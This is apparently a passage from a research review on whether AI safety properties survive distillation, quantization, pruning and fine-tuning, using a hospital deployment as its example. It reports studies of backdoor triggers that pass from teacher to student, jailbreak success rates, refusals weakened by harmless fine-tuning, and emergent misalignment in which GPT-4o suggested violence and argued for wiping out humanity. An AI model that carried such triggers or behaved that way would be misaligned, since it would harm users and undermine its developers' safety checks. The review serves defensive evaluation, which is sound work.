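Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two properties that a teacher might have without the student's developer knowing. Some teachers had trained on benchmark questions. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse when a prompt contained a trigger and answer normally otherwise. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", two were numbers, and one combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

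A Qwen3-1.7B teacher trained students with 1.7 and 0.6 billion weights, and a Gemma-4B teacher trained students with 4 and 2 billion. The researchers used four channels, which combined either lists of numbers or Dolly, a public collection of ordinary questions, with either sampled text or output probabilities from the teacher. The table shows averages over the four students, and its backdoor results are for the trigger made of common words.

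| Channel | Change on GPQA, points | Change on ARC-Challenge, points | Refusals when triggered | Highest for any student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, sampled text | +3.2 | +2.4 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Numbers, probabilities | +1.9 | +1.9 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Dolly, sampled text | +4.8 | +3.2 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Dolly, probabilities | +4.8 | +2.5 | 57.5% | 85.5% |

Benchmark scores rose on average through every channel, but not for every student. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, five of the eight Gemma results fell slightly. The larger Gemma student already scored higher than its teacher, so it had little to gain.

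To check whether extra training of any kind would have helped, the researchers also distilled the 0.6-billion-parameter student from a teacher that hadn't seen the benchmarks. Training on this ordinary teacher's numbers raised the student's GPQA score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers. That difference is only three of the test's 198 questions, and the students began at about the level of guessing. The result on ARC-Challenge is much stronger. The student scored 56.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% with the ordinary teacher's, a difference of about 100 questions. This is also surprising, because the student and its teacher had different starting weights. Most of the results come from a single training run, so someone should repeat the experiment before treating it as an exception to the shared-model condition.

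The backdoor behaved differently. Teachers refused in at least 98.5% of triggered cases, but students trained on sampled text refused no more often than the original models. When trained on the teacher's probabilities on Dolly, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered prompts and about 4% of the same prompts without the trigger. The teacher's text probably contained few refusals, while the teacher's probabilities could reveal a slight tendency to refuse that never showed up in the text.

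Searching for the teacher's exact refusal sentence gave a refusal rate of 0% for every student, because the students had learned to refuse in their own words. Only an AI judge, which agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 examples, detected the refusals. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat distillation as a reliable barrier against hidden properties, even though distillation on sampled text blocked this one.

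### Refusals and resistance to attack

Distillation also changes ordinary safety behaviour unpredictably. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), training on a DeepSeek model's reasoning raised the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 7.9% to 58.6%. Similar training made two Qwen models harder to attack and had little effect on two others.

Training a student on safe refusals doesn't guarantee safety either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became easier to jailbreak, although only 3.1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) worked on o1-mini itself. The paper suggests that the students may have magnified small flaws in the teacher, but further training on harmless data can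 also weaken a model's safeguards.

A student can also keep faults from the base model it started from. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traced some of its students' unsafe answers back to their base models, and made the students safer by filtering out answers that looked like the base model's. A review of the teacher can't find these faults, because the teacher never had them.

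### Accounting for what a student loses

Wang argues that developers should measure such losses directly, since a retained score doesn't imply retained capabilities. For a capability c that the main score misses, the off-metric loss is

Δ_c = the average of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x)) over cases x drawn from D_c

T is the teacher and S is the student. D_c is a set of cases where the capability matters, φ_c is what the tester observes about the capability, and d_c measures how far apart the observations for T and S are.

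For referrals, D_c might be 200 difficult cases that all need a specialist, and d_c might be 1 when the models disagree and 0 when they agree. Suppose the large model refers 180 of these patients. The student misses 20 of those 180 but refers 12 of the 20 that the large model missed. The models therefore disagree on 32 of the 200 cases, so the loss is 0.16.

However, 12 of those 32 disagreements are improvements. A distance doesn't show which model was right, so the hospital also needs a one-sided version that counts only the referrals the student lost, which is 20/200, or 0.10.

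Wang proposes that developers publish their findings in a Distillation Loss Statement, which has eight items. The table shows a completed statement for the hospital, with invented details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Advice to junior doctors at night |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on 1,000 past cases: 90.0% for the teacher, 89.5% for the student |
| Critical capabilities beyond it | Referring emergencies, stating confidence, declining questions outside medicine |
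| Preservation targets | The large model's referrals and confidence on the same cases |
| Stress distributions | Rare emergencies, incomplete histories, children |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Missed 20 referrals that the large model made; nobody tested children |
| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Shorter explanations; fewer refusals of harmless questions |
| Deployment implication | Adults only, until the supplier fixes the missed referrals |

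Wang lets the people who know the use decide how large a loss is acceptable. The statement would show the hospital that nobody had tested the student model on children, but it doesn't make a student model safe.

### When a teacher's trait should be lost

One objection to requiring a close match is that a student improves when it loses its teacher's faults. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma-3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests under one prompt format, while the student refused 10%. The researchers changed the format because a closer match would have made the student refuse more harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly every harmless instruction, but the student learned from the teacher's safety behaviour without becoming over-cautious.

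Wang accepts the objection and asks developers to say which differences they intended. This works only if they check both sides of the change. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, give a simple model of why. Let R be the share of ordinary requests that a model answers and S the share of hazardous ones that it refuses. Then

log [R / (1 − R)] + log [S / (1 − S)] = K

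where K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. Making a model more willing to answer raises R and lowers S, but leaves K the same. In published data from one model, K stayed near 3.5. At that level, a model that handles 85% of both kinds correctly could refuse 95% of hazardous requests only by answering just 63% of ordinary ones. A student that refuses fewer harmless questions is therefore clearly better only if it refuses at least as many harmful ones.

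Du and colleagues also predict that repeated distillation into students that are too small will drive K to zero, so that the models no longer distinguish hazardous requests from ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

### What repair restores

If a student has lost something important, the supplier may be able to repair it without repeating the distillation. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of good and bad answers to adjust students with up to 1.2 billion weights. The data used for distillation are often unavailable, so they limited how much each student's outputs could change on a substitute dataset.

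On held-out examples, the students' preference for good answers over bad ones improved by 5% to 9% for ethics and by 2% to 6% for truthfulness. These are changes in a preference score, so an 8% improvement doesn't mean 8% fewer unethical answers. The students' ability to predict text got worse by at most 1.6%, and sometimes improved slightly.

Shubham and colleagues compared each repaired student with the same student before repair, not with its teacher. They showed that repair can improve a student, but not how much it recovers of what the student lost in distillation. They also didn't test referrals, resistance to jailbreaks or free-form answers, so the hospital would have to rerun its own tests after a repair.

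### Which claims carry over to the student

The hospital can infer very little about the student's behaviour from the teacher's safety case. Given the evidence, it should expect the teacher's known faults to reappear in the student until tests show otherwise, but it shouldn't assume the teacher's safeguards will.

| Claim about the large model | What the hospital should do for the student |
|---|---|
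| A pharmacist checks every dose | Assume it, if the pharmacist's duties and workload stay the same |
| It is accurate on ordinary cases | Test it; students often do well here, and the test is cheap |
| It refers emergencies and declines unsuitable questions | Test it on difficult cases, in both directions |
| Its confidence is a reliable warning | Test it and reset the alarm |
| Its explanations are sound | Have clinicians check the student's own explanations |
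| It resists manipulation | Attack the student directly |
| It has no hidden trigger or bias | Investigate the student's base model and training data, which may have brought in their own |
| It can't do something dangerous | Test it, since a student can outperform its teacher and keep abilities from its base model |
| It recommends the wrong dose of a certain drug | Assume the student does too, until a test shows otherwise |

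The hospital can still use the old safety case to identify which properties matter, and it can reuse the earlier review's test cases and the large model's answers to them. But the hospital has to run the tests on the exact file it will install, because the supplier may compress or retrain the student after distilling it.

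## Experiments on retraining, compression and further training

The hospital's student has its own weights, so the hospital has to rebuild much of the teacher's safety case. Other changes seem smaller, such as running the same training recipe again, storing the same weights at lower precision, or training them a little longer. The hospital could accept these changes without new safety tests if something easy to measure predicted how far safety behaviour would move. Experiments on all three kinds of change suggest that the distance between the weights, the amount of extra training and the benchmark score are each unreliable predictors.

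### The same recipe with another random seed

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and a developer who changes only the seed gets a different model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. Stress tests reveal these differences by examining behaviour that the usual test leaves out. Suppose two retrained copies of the hospital's large model both get 90% on the 1,000 past cases, but one refers patients because of their symptoms and the other because of phrases that worried doctors tend to use. The two copies might perform differently on cases written up by a new group of junior doctors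 who write differently.

A related term, predictive multiplicity, describes equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to explain how well those systems perform for specific individuals, and that disagreement between equally good models is a suitable measure of this. Disagreement can also expose mistakes, but *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that comparing copies cannot reveal a mistake that every copy makes.

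*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the random seed matters for safety. The researchers took 75 published language models with a billion weights each, three seeds for each of 25 training datasets. They ran the same safety training on each model twice, separately and with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past one model's refusals with how often it got past the other's, correcting for sampling noise.

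| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Data, code and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Data and code, with different seeds | 0.814 |
| Code only, with different data and separate runs | 0.779 |

The first three rows come from one data collection and the last is an average over all 25. Models from a single pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses. Models from separate runs on the same data were only slightly more alike than models trained on different data.

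The second row seems to be the closest anyone has come to reproducing a published language model and then comparing the copy's safety with the original's. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the 75 models twice more, using the original code, data, data order and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. Only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in how graphics chips calculate could differ. Even so, the new models resembled the original barely more than a run with a fresh seed did. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had trouble rebuilding a market model because its description left a trading rule unclear, but Chang and colleagues' copies differed from the original even with a complete recipe. A developer who works from a published description has less information and can't expect a closer match.

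This affects anyone who has adapted safeguards to a particular model. The researchers ranked 91 attack templates by how well they worked on each model. The same template ranked first for both models in 67% of pairs from a single pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. If the hospital had built a filter against the most effective attacks on its old model, it might well miss the most effective attacks on a retrained one.

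The recipe is a better guide to how often a model gives in than to which prompts it gives in to. The choice of data collection explained about half the variation in the overall rate (uncertainty range 12% to 70%). When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, they still ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. The automatic judge in this study missed many refusals. Human labels on four of the models confirmed that separate runs differ more, but gave only a rough estimate of how much.

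An overall score can also depend on the seed. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three seeds of one recipe for a small Turkish model scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness, while the last fourteen versions across all recipes ranged from 75 to 82. The same three seeds failed an identity test 46, 30 and 59 times.

Training compute can't predict any of these differences, because it was the same for every seed. Distance between the weights isn't a useful predictor either, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and sharing the starting weights made no detectable difference to which jailbreaks worked. The best predictor was whether two models came from the same pretraining run. A retrained copy therefore needs its own attack tests, even if its recipe and exam score match the original's.

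### The same weights at lower precision

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, but each weight can then take only sixteen values. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounded values. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M.

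In 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reported that common quantization methods changed accuracy by at most about 2% while flipping up to 13.6% of answers. The flips cancel out because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so quantization changes more of those. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones would change 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones. If 30 of those 53 became right, its score would stay the same.

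Later studies looked at refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion weights in several formats. An AI judge labelled the refusals, and the table shows the largest change for any model.

| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Models tested | Largest change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
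| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

Within the llama.cpp formats, fewer bits mostly meant larger changes. But AWQ and GPTQ, at 4 bits, did far more damage than Q2_K at 2. The damage didn't show in the quality scores. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher than the original on BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference answer, but 68 points lower on a direct test of refusals. Across the six models, each pair of quality and safety measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

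Quantization can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of small models refused nearly the same share of harmless requests at full precision (18.6%) and at 4 bits (19.1%), even though the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B.

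Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that no quantization method is always safest. The best method varied at 4 bits, while vector quantization, which rounds weights in groups, did best at 2 bits.

### Why the size of the rounding error is a poor guide

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights to see whether a 4-bit copy changes its refusals simply because its weights have moved. If so, any movement of that size would have the same effect.

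The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the lower compliance doesn't mean it had become better at recognising harm. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it, the 4-bit copy went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

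Kaya then subtracted Llama's original weights from its rounded weights to get the rounding error, and added different versions of that error to the original weights.

| Change to Llama's weights | Change in compliance with jailbreaks, points |
|---|---|
| The real rounding error | −10.3 |
| Half the error | −5.8 |
| The error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | −1.1 |

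The result for the reversed error could be chance, but it differs clearly from the result for the real one. The six random errors changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. So a weight change of this size can raise or lower refusals by several points, depending on the particular error. A developer who knows only how far the weights have moved can't tell whether the copy will refuse more or less.

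Kaya's results rule out two other shortcuts. One is to check how much probability the copy gives to the original's own replies. Applying half the rounding error to Llama barely changed this probability but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. The other is to count bits per weight. Q4_K_M didn't change compliance in Llama or Qwen, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did change it in Qwen.

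Kaya and Kadadekar even report different results for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each cut its refusals by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version didn't change significantly and the GPTQ version complied slightly less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks. They also tested different files, each with its own rounding error, so a published result for the same model and format may not apply to the file that the hospital installs.

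Single verdicts are too noisy for such a test. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), unchanged models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, where sampling is least random, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The hospital has to compare rates over many prompts. Preferably, it would also test an 8-bit copy to see how much a nearly harmless change shifts those rates.

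The case for treating compression as a small change is strongest at 8 bits. Neither Kaya nor *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* found a significant change at that level after correcting for multiple tests, and the largest change Kadadekar found was 2.6 points. But there are exceptions. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by changing how it samples words. The attack worked 29.8% of the time on the original model, 39.1% on an 8-bit AWQ version and 42.4% on a 4-bit one.

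Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that retrain the model as part of quantization. Even with harmless training data, the success rate of ordinary harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 15.1–41.7% at 8 bits and 16.9–42.3% at 4 bits. The retraining probably did more harm than the rounding, since the two ranges are so similar.

### Bias and confidence after quantization

Averages also hide changes in bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed level. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. The 4-bit versions changed four to six times as much as the 8-bit ones. Larger models had no consistent advantage in this study, although *Accuracy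 is Not All You Need* had found fewer flips in them.

They found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, so the hospital can first test the questions on which the original model was nearly undecided. *Sirius-Tiamat* also cites a report on 19 language models in which the share of flips was close to the total variation distance between the original's probabilities and the copy's. That distance can indicate how many answers will change, but not whether the changes will be safe.

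The hospital's low-confidence alarm depends on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Quantization has a small effect on calibration on average. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower confidence at 4 bits in most cases, with larger drops for some combinations of model and task. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which 4-bit GPTQ made calibration worse, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure, which are the ones the alarm is meant to flag. According to the same paper, developers can recalibrate a model after quantizing it.

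### The same weights with parts removed

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing some of its weights or whole layers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and at most 5% in calling software functions. They also got worse at refusing unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. On a balanced test of this, where guessing scores 50%, they kept 29% to 64% of their original lead over guessing.

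A benchmark would have caught this damage, because the model could no longer do arithmetic. The effects of milder pruning are harder to catch with a benchmark. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that as more of a Llama model's weights were removed, its accuracy barely changed but its flips rose steadily.

The effect of pruning on refusals depends on which weights a developer removes as well as how many. Pruning can increase refusals if the developer chooses the weights for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), it raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

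Developers usually follow pruning with a short training run to restore lost abilities, so a pruned model may have gone through two changes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code. The model then began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

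They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither produced the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

The reported rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

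Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They found the effect again in GPT-4o. Of twelve open models, only two showed it with both seeds tried, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one seed, so a developer who had tried a single seed could have wrongly concluded that one of these models was immune.

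The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, a DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but misalignment rose sharply after that. A developer who watched only the coding score would have seen little difference between the safe version and the misaligned one. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, which kept at least 90% of what the model had learned in five of the seven affected runs. But they counted a version as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that the misalignment lies within a margin.

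Other kinds of data have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls had the same training settings but hardly changed, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

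Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so matching that rate wouldn't show that two fine-tuned models pose the same risks. Each result comes from a single seed, which is a weakness given what Schreiber and Goldstein found.

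A tiny change to the weights can be enough to misalign a model. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest additions that developers make to a model. The direction of the change may be more informative than its size, as it was for rounding errors. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that detects emergent misalignment during training by comparing the change in weights with a known direction for misalignment, but so far only in models with about 7 billion weights.

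### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models on each of five ordinary datasets, using three seeds per model. Every run used 1,600 examples over 200 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The table shows how many of the 21 runs on each dataset raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

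| Training data | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Median rise, points |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 | 22 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 | 22 |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 | Mostly within a few points of zero |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 | Within a few points of zero |

Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after training on any of the three instruction datasets, and with at most 1.4% after training on the mathematics or medical questions. When Cao and colleagues adjusted all the weights of two models instead, training on the instruction datasets raised compliance to between 41% and 84%.

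However, the kind of data alone doesn't determine whether training weakens a model's safety. The three mathematics runs that weakened refusals were all on one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same mathematics dataset also substantially weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no change in that model. The two studies used different methods, and a hospital couldn't know in advance which result its own run would resemble.

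The choice of random seed adds more uncertainty. In Cao and colleagues' runs, changing only the seed typically moved harmful compliance by 5 points, and in one case by 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case tested, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

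Stopping early helps less here than with emergent misalignment. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. None of these studies directly tested whether distance in weights predicts the loss of refusals. But the amount of training couldn't predict which of the 105 runs in the table would lose them, because it was the same in every run. A rule that exempted short training runs from review would have exempted all 105, including the 57 that raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points.

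## Comparing the internal mechanisms of two models

The size of a change to a model's weights poorly predicts how its behaviour will change, so researchers have tried to compare what the weights compute. As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these, compare them across models and alter them. The hospital can't do this with its large model, because the cloud provider returns only text. It would have to ask the developer or the supplier.

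### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Someone who claims that two models share a mechanism could mean at least four things.

| Sense | What the models share | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Inputs that are alike inside one model are alike inside the other | Similarity scores |
| Same features | The same concepts, such as fever, appear in both models' activations | Model diffing |
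| Same causal structure | The same intermediate steps determine the answer | Swapping internal states between inputs |
| Same weights | Every number that training set | Comparing the files |

The claims generally get stronger down the table, though the middle rows are less neatly ordered because two models may share concepts and use them differently. Identical weights guarantee the other three kinds of similarity, apart from rounding. Those three don't guarantee identical weights, since reordering a network's neurons changes its weights without changing what it computes. A student's weights always differ from its teacher's, so only the first three senses matter for the hospital.

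### Similar representations

The most common similarity score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues popularised in 2019. It takes four steps:

1. Give both models the same n inputs and record one layer's activations for each input.
2. Subtract each activation's average over the inputs.
3. For each model, multiply the activations for every pair of inputs and add up the products. This gives a table of how alike the inputs are inside that model. Call the tables K and L.
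4. Calculate how well the two tables match:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale, and should be near 0 if they are unrelated. Both tables are n by n however large the models are, so CKA can compare a small student with a large teacher.

With too few inputs, the score is misleadingly high. If two models each produce p unrelated random numbers for each of n inputs, the ordinary formula gives about p / (p + n) instead of zero. With 4,096 activations, that is 0.80 for the hospital's 1,000 past cases and would be 0.04 for 100,000 cases. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias is smaller for real activations, because they vary in fewer independent ways than random numbers do.

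*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates the problem on real neural recordings. Shuffling the data so that responses no longer matched their stimuli changed ordinary CKA little. A corrected version was positive only when the pairing was right. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and proposes a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

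Even with more data, CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a developer erased from a model one independent direction that had a tenth of the variance of the largest. CKA between the original and the edited model would stay above 0.99, even if the model had used that direction to decide whom to refer. Signals that matter for safety can be this faint. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found a direction in GPT-2 that helps predict the model's errors and is almost at right angles to the direction of greatest variation. A student can therefore have a high CKA and still have lost something important.

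### Shared and missing features

Model diffing looks for specific differences instead of a single score. One tool for it is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to concepts a person can recognise. It learns one dictionary for both models:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at each token.
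2. Convert each pair of recordings into a single list of feature strengths f_i, most of them zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activations from that list. Every feature i has two directions for this, d_i1 for the first model and d_i2 for the second.
4. Adjust the dictionary to minimise the rebuilding errors plus a penalty, λ Σ f_i × (|d_i1| + |d_i2|), which favours explanations with few features.
5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If one is close to zero, only the other model seems to have that feature.

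Anthropic's researchers compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found that the two shared most features, though small groups of features appeared in only one model.

Some of the apparent differences come from the method. The penalty can lead training to shrink a weak direction to zero, so a feature that both models have may appear in only one. In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found many such false differences between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. After they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, those that still appeared only in the chat model included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, which are plausible products of chat training.

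Researchers at OpenAI used a related tool in 2025 to study emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that one, linked to toxic characters, had become more active. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. This is more convincing than a list of differences because the researchers altered the feature and saw the behaviour change.

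A dictionary can also miss features. Carmichael reports that sparse autoencoders, the single-model version of a crosscoder, partly obscured the error-predicting direction in GPT-2. So even if the supplier finds no missing features in the student, the student may lack one that the dictionary never captured.

### Swapping internal states

Two models can contain the same concepts but use them differently. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests whether a network follows a particular set of steps. The researcher writes the steps as a simple algorithm, guesses where the network stores each intermediate result, and replaces one of those results with its value from another input.

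Suppose someone thinks the large model determines whether the symptoms are severe and whether the patient is vulnerable, then refers the patient if either is true. They also think a certain part of layer 12 stores the result about severity.

| | Severe? | Vulnerable? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with crushing chest pain | Yes | No | Refer |
| Baby with a mild cough | No | Yes | Refer |
| The adult's case, with the baby's severity swapped in | No | No | Don't refer |

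The researcher runs the baby's case and saves the activations in that part of layer 12. They then run the adult's case and replace the activations there with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the model should decide not to refer the adult, although it normally refers both patients. If that part of the layer instead stores the final decision, the model will still refer the adult. The researcher repeats this for many pairs and counts how often the algorithm predicts the result.

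To compare two models, the researcher tests the same algorithm on both. It doesn't matter if the two models store severity in different layers. If the algorithm predicts the result of nearly every swap in both, they share this causal structure for this kind of case. They may still judge severity differently, because the algorithm treats that judgment as a single step.

### Same answers by different routes

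Modular addition is a clear example of a task where different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. It is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add on a clock with 113 numbers. The network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

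Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found that networks with slightly different designs learn another method. These networks find the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. The researchers called the two methods Clock and Pizza.

Both networks give the right answers. But when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 3 and 9, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so a Pizza network needs extra circles with the numbers in different positions. Its confidence therefore depends on how far apart the numbers are, while a Clock network's hardly does. Someone who compared only the final answers would miss this difference, but someone who compared the probabilities could find it without looking inside either network.

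In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that Clock and Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. This can be true even if the two are different algorithms when described in more detail. Whether two models have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and anyone writing a safety case would have to specify how much detail is needed.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* provides an example from language models, though very small ones with 76 to 84 million weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The paper compares five designs. Some pick twelve experts at once, while others pick four in each of three rounds and update the token's activations between rounds. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 33.9 and 34.7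 across all five designs and three random seeds.

In the basic three-step design, the first two updates pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.81 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). Giving each step its own settings lowered the cosine to 0.05 but left perplexity about the same. The design does sometimes matter, because a standard router with about five times as many routing weights reached a perplexity of 32.8, outside the range.

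The study also compared the experts in models trained with different seeds. Their weights were no more alike than would be expected by chance. But each expert and its closest counterpart shared about five of the 20 words each promoted most, far more than chance would produce. This suggests the experts had partly similar roles, which comparing weights would not have shown.

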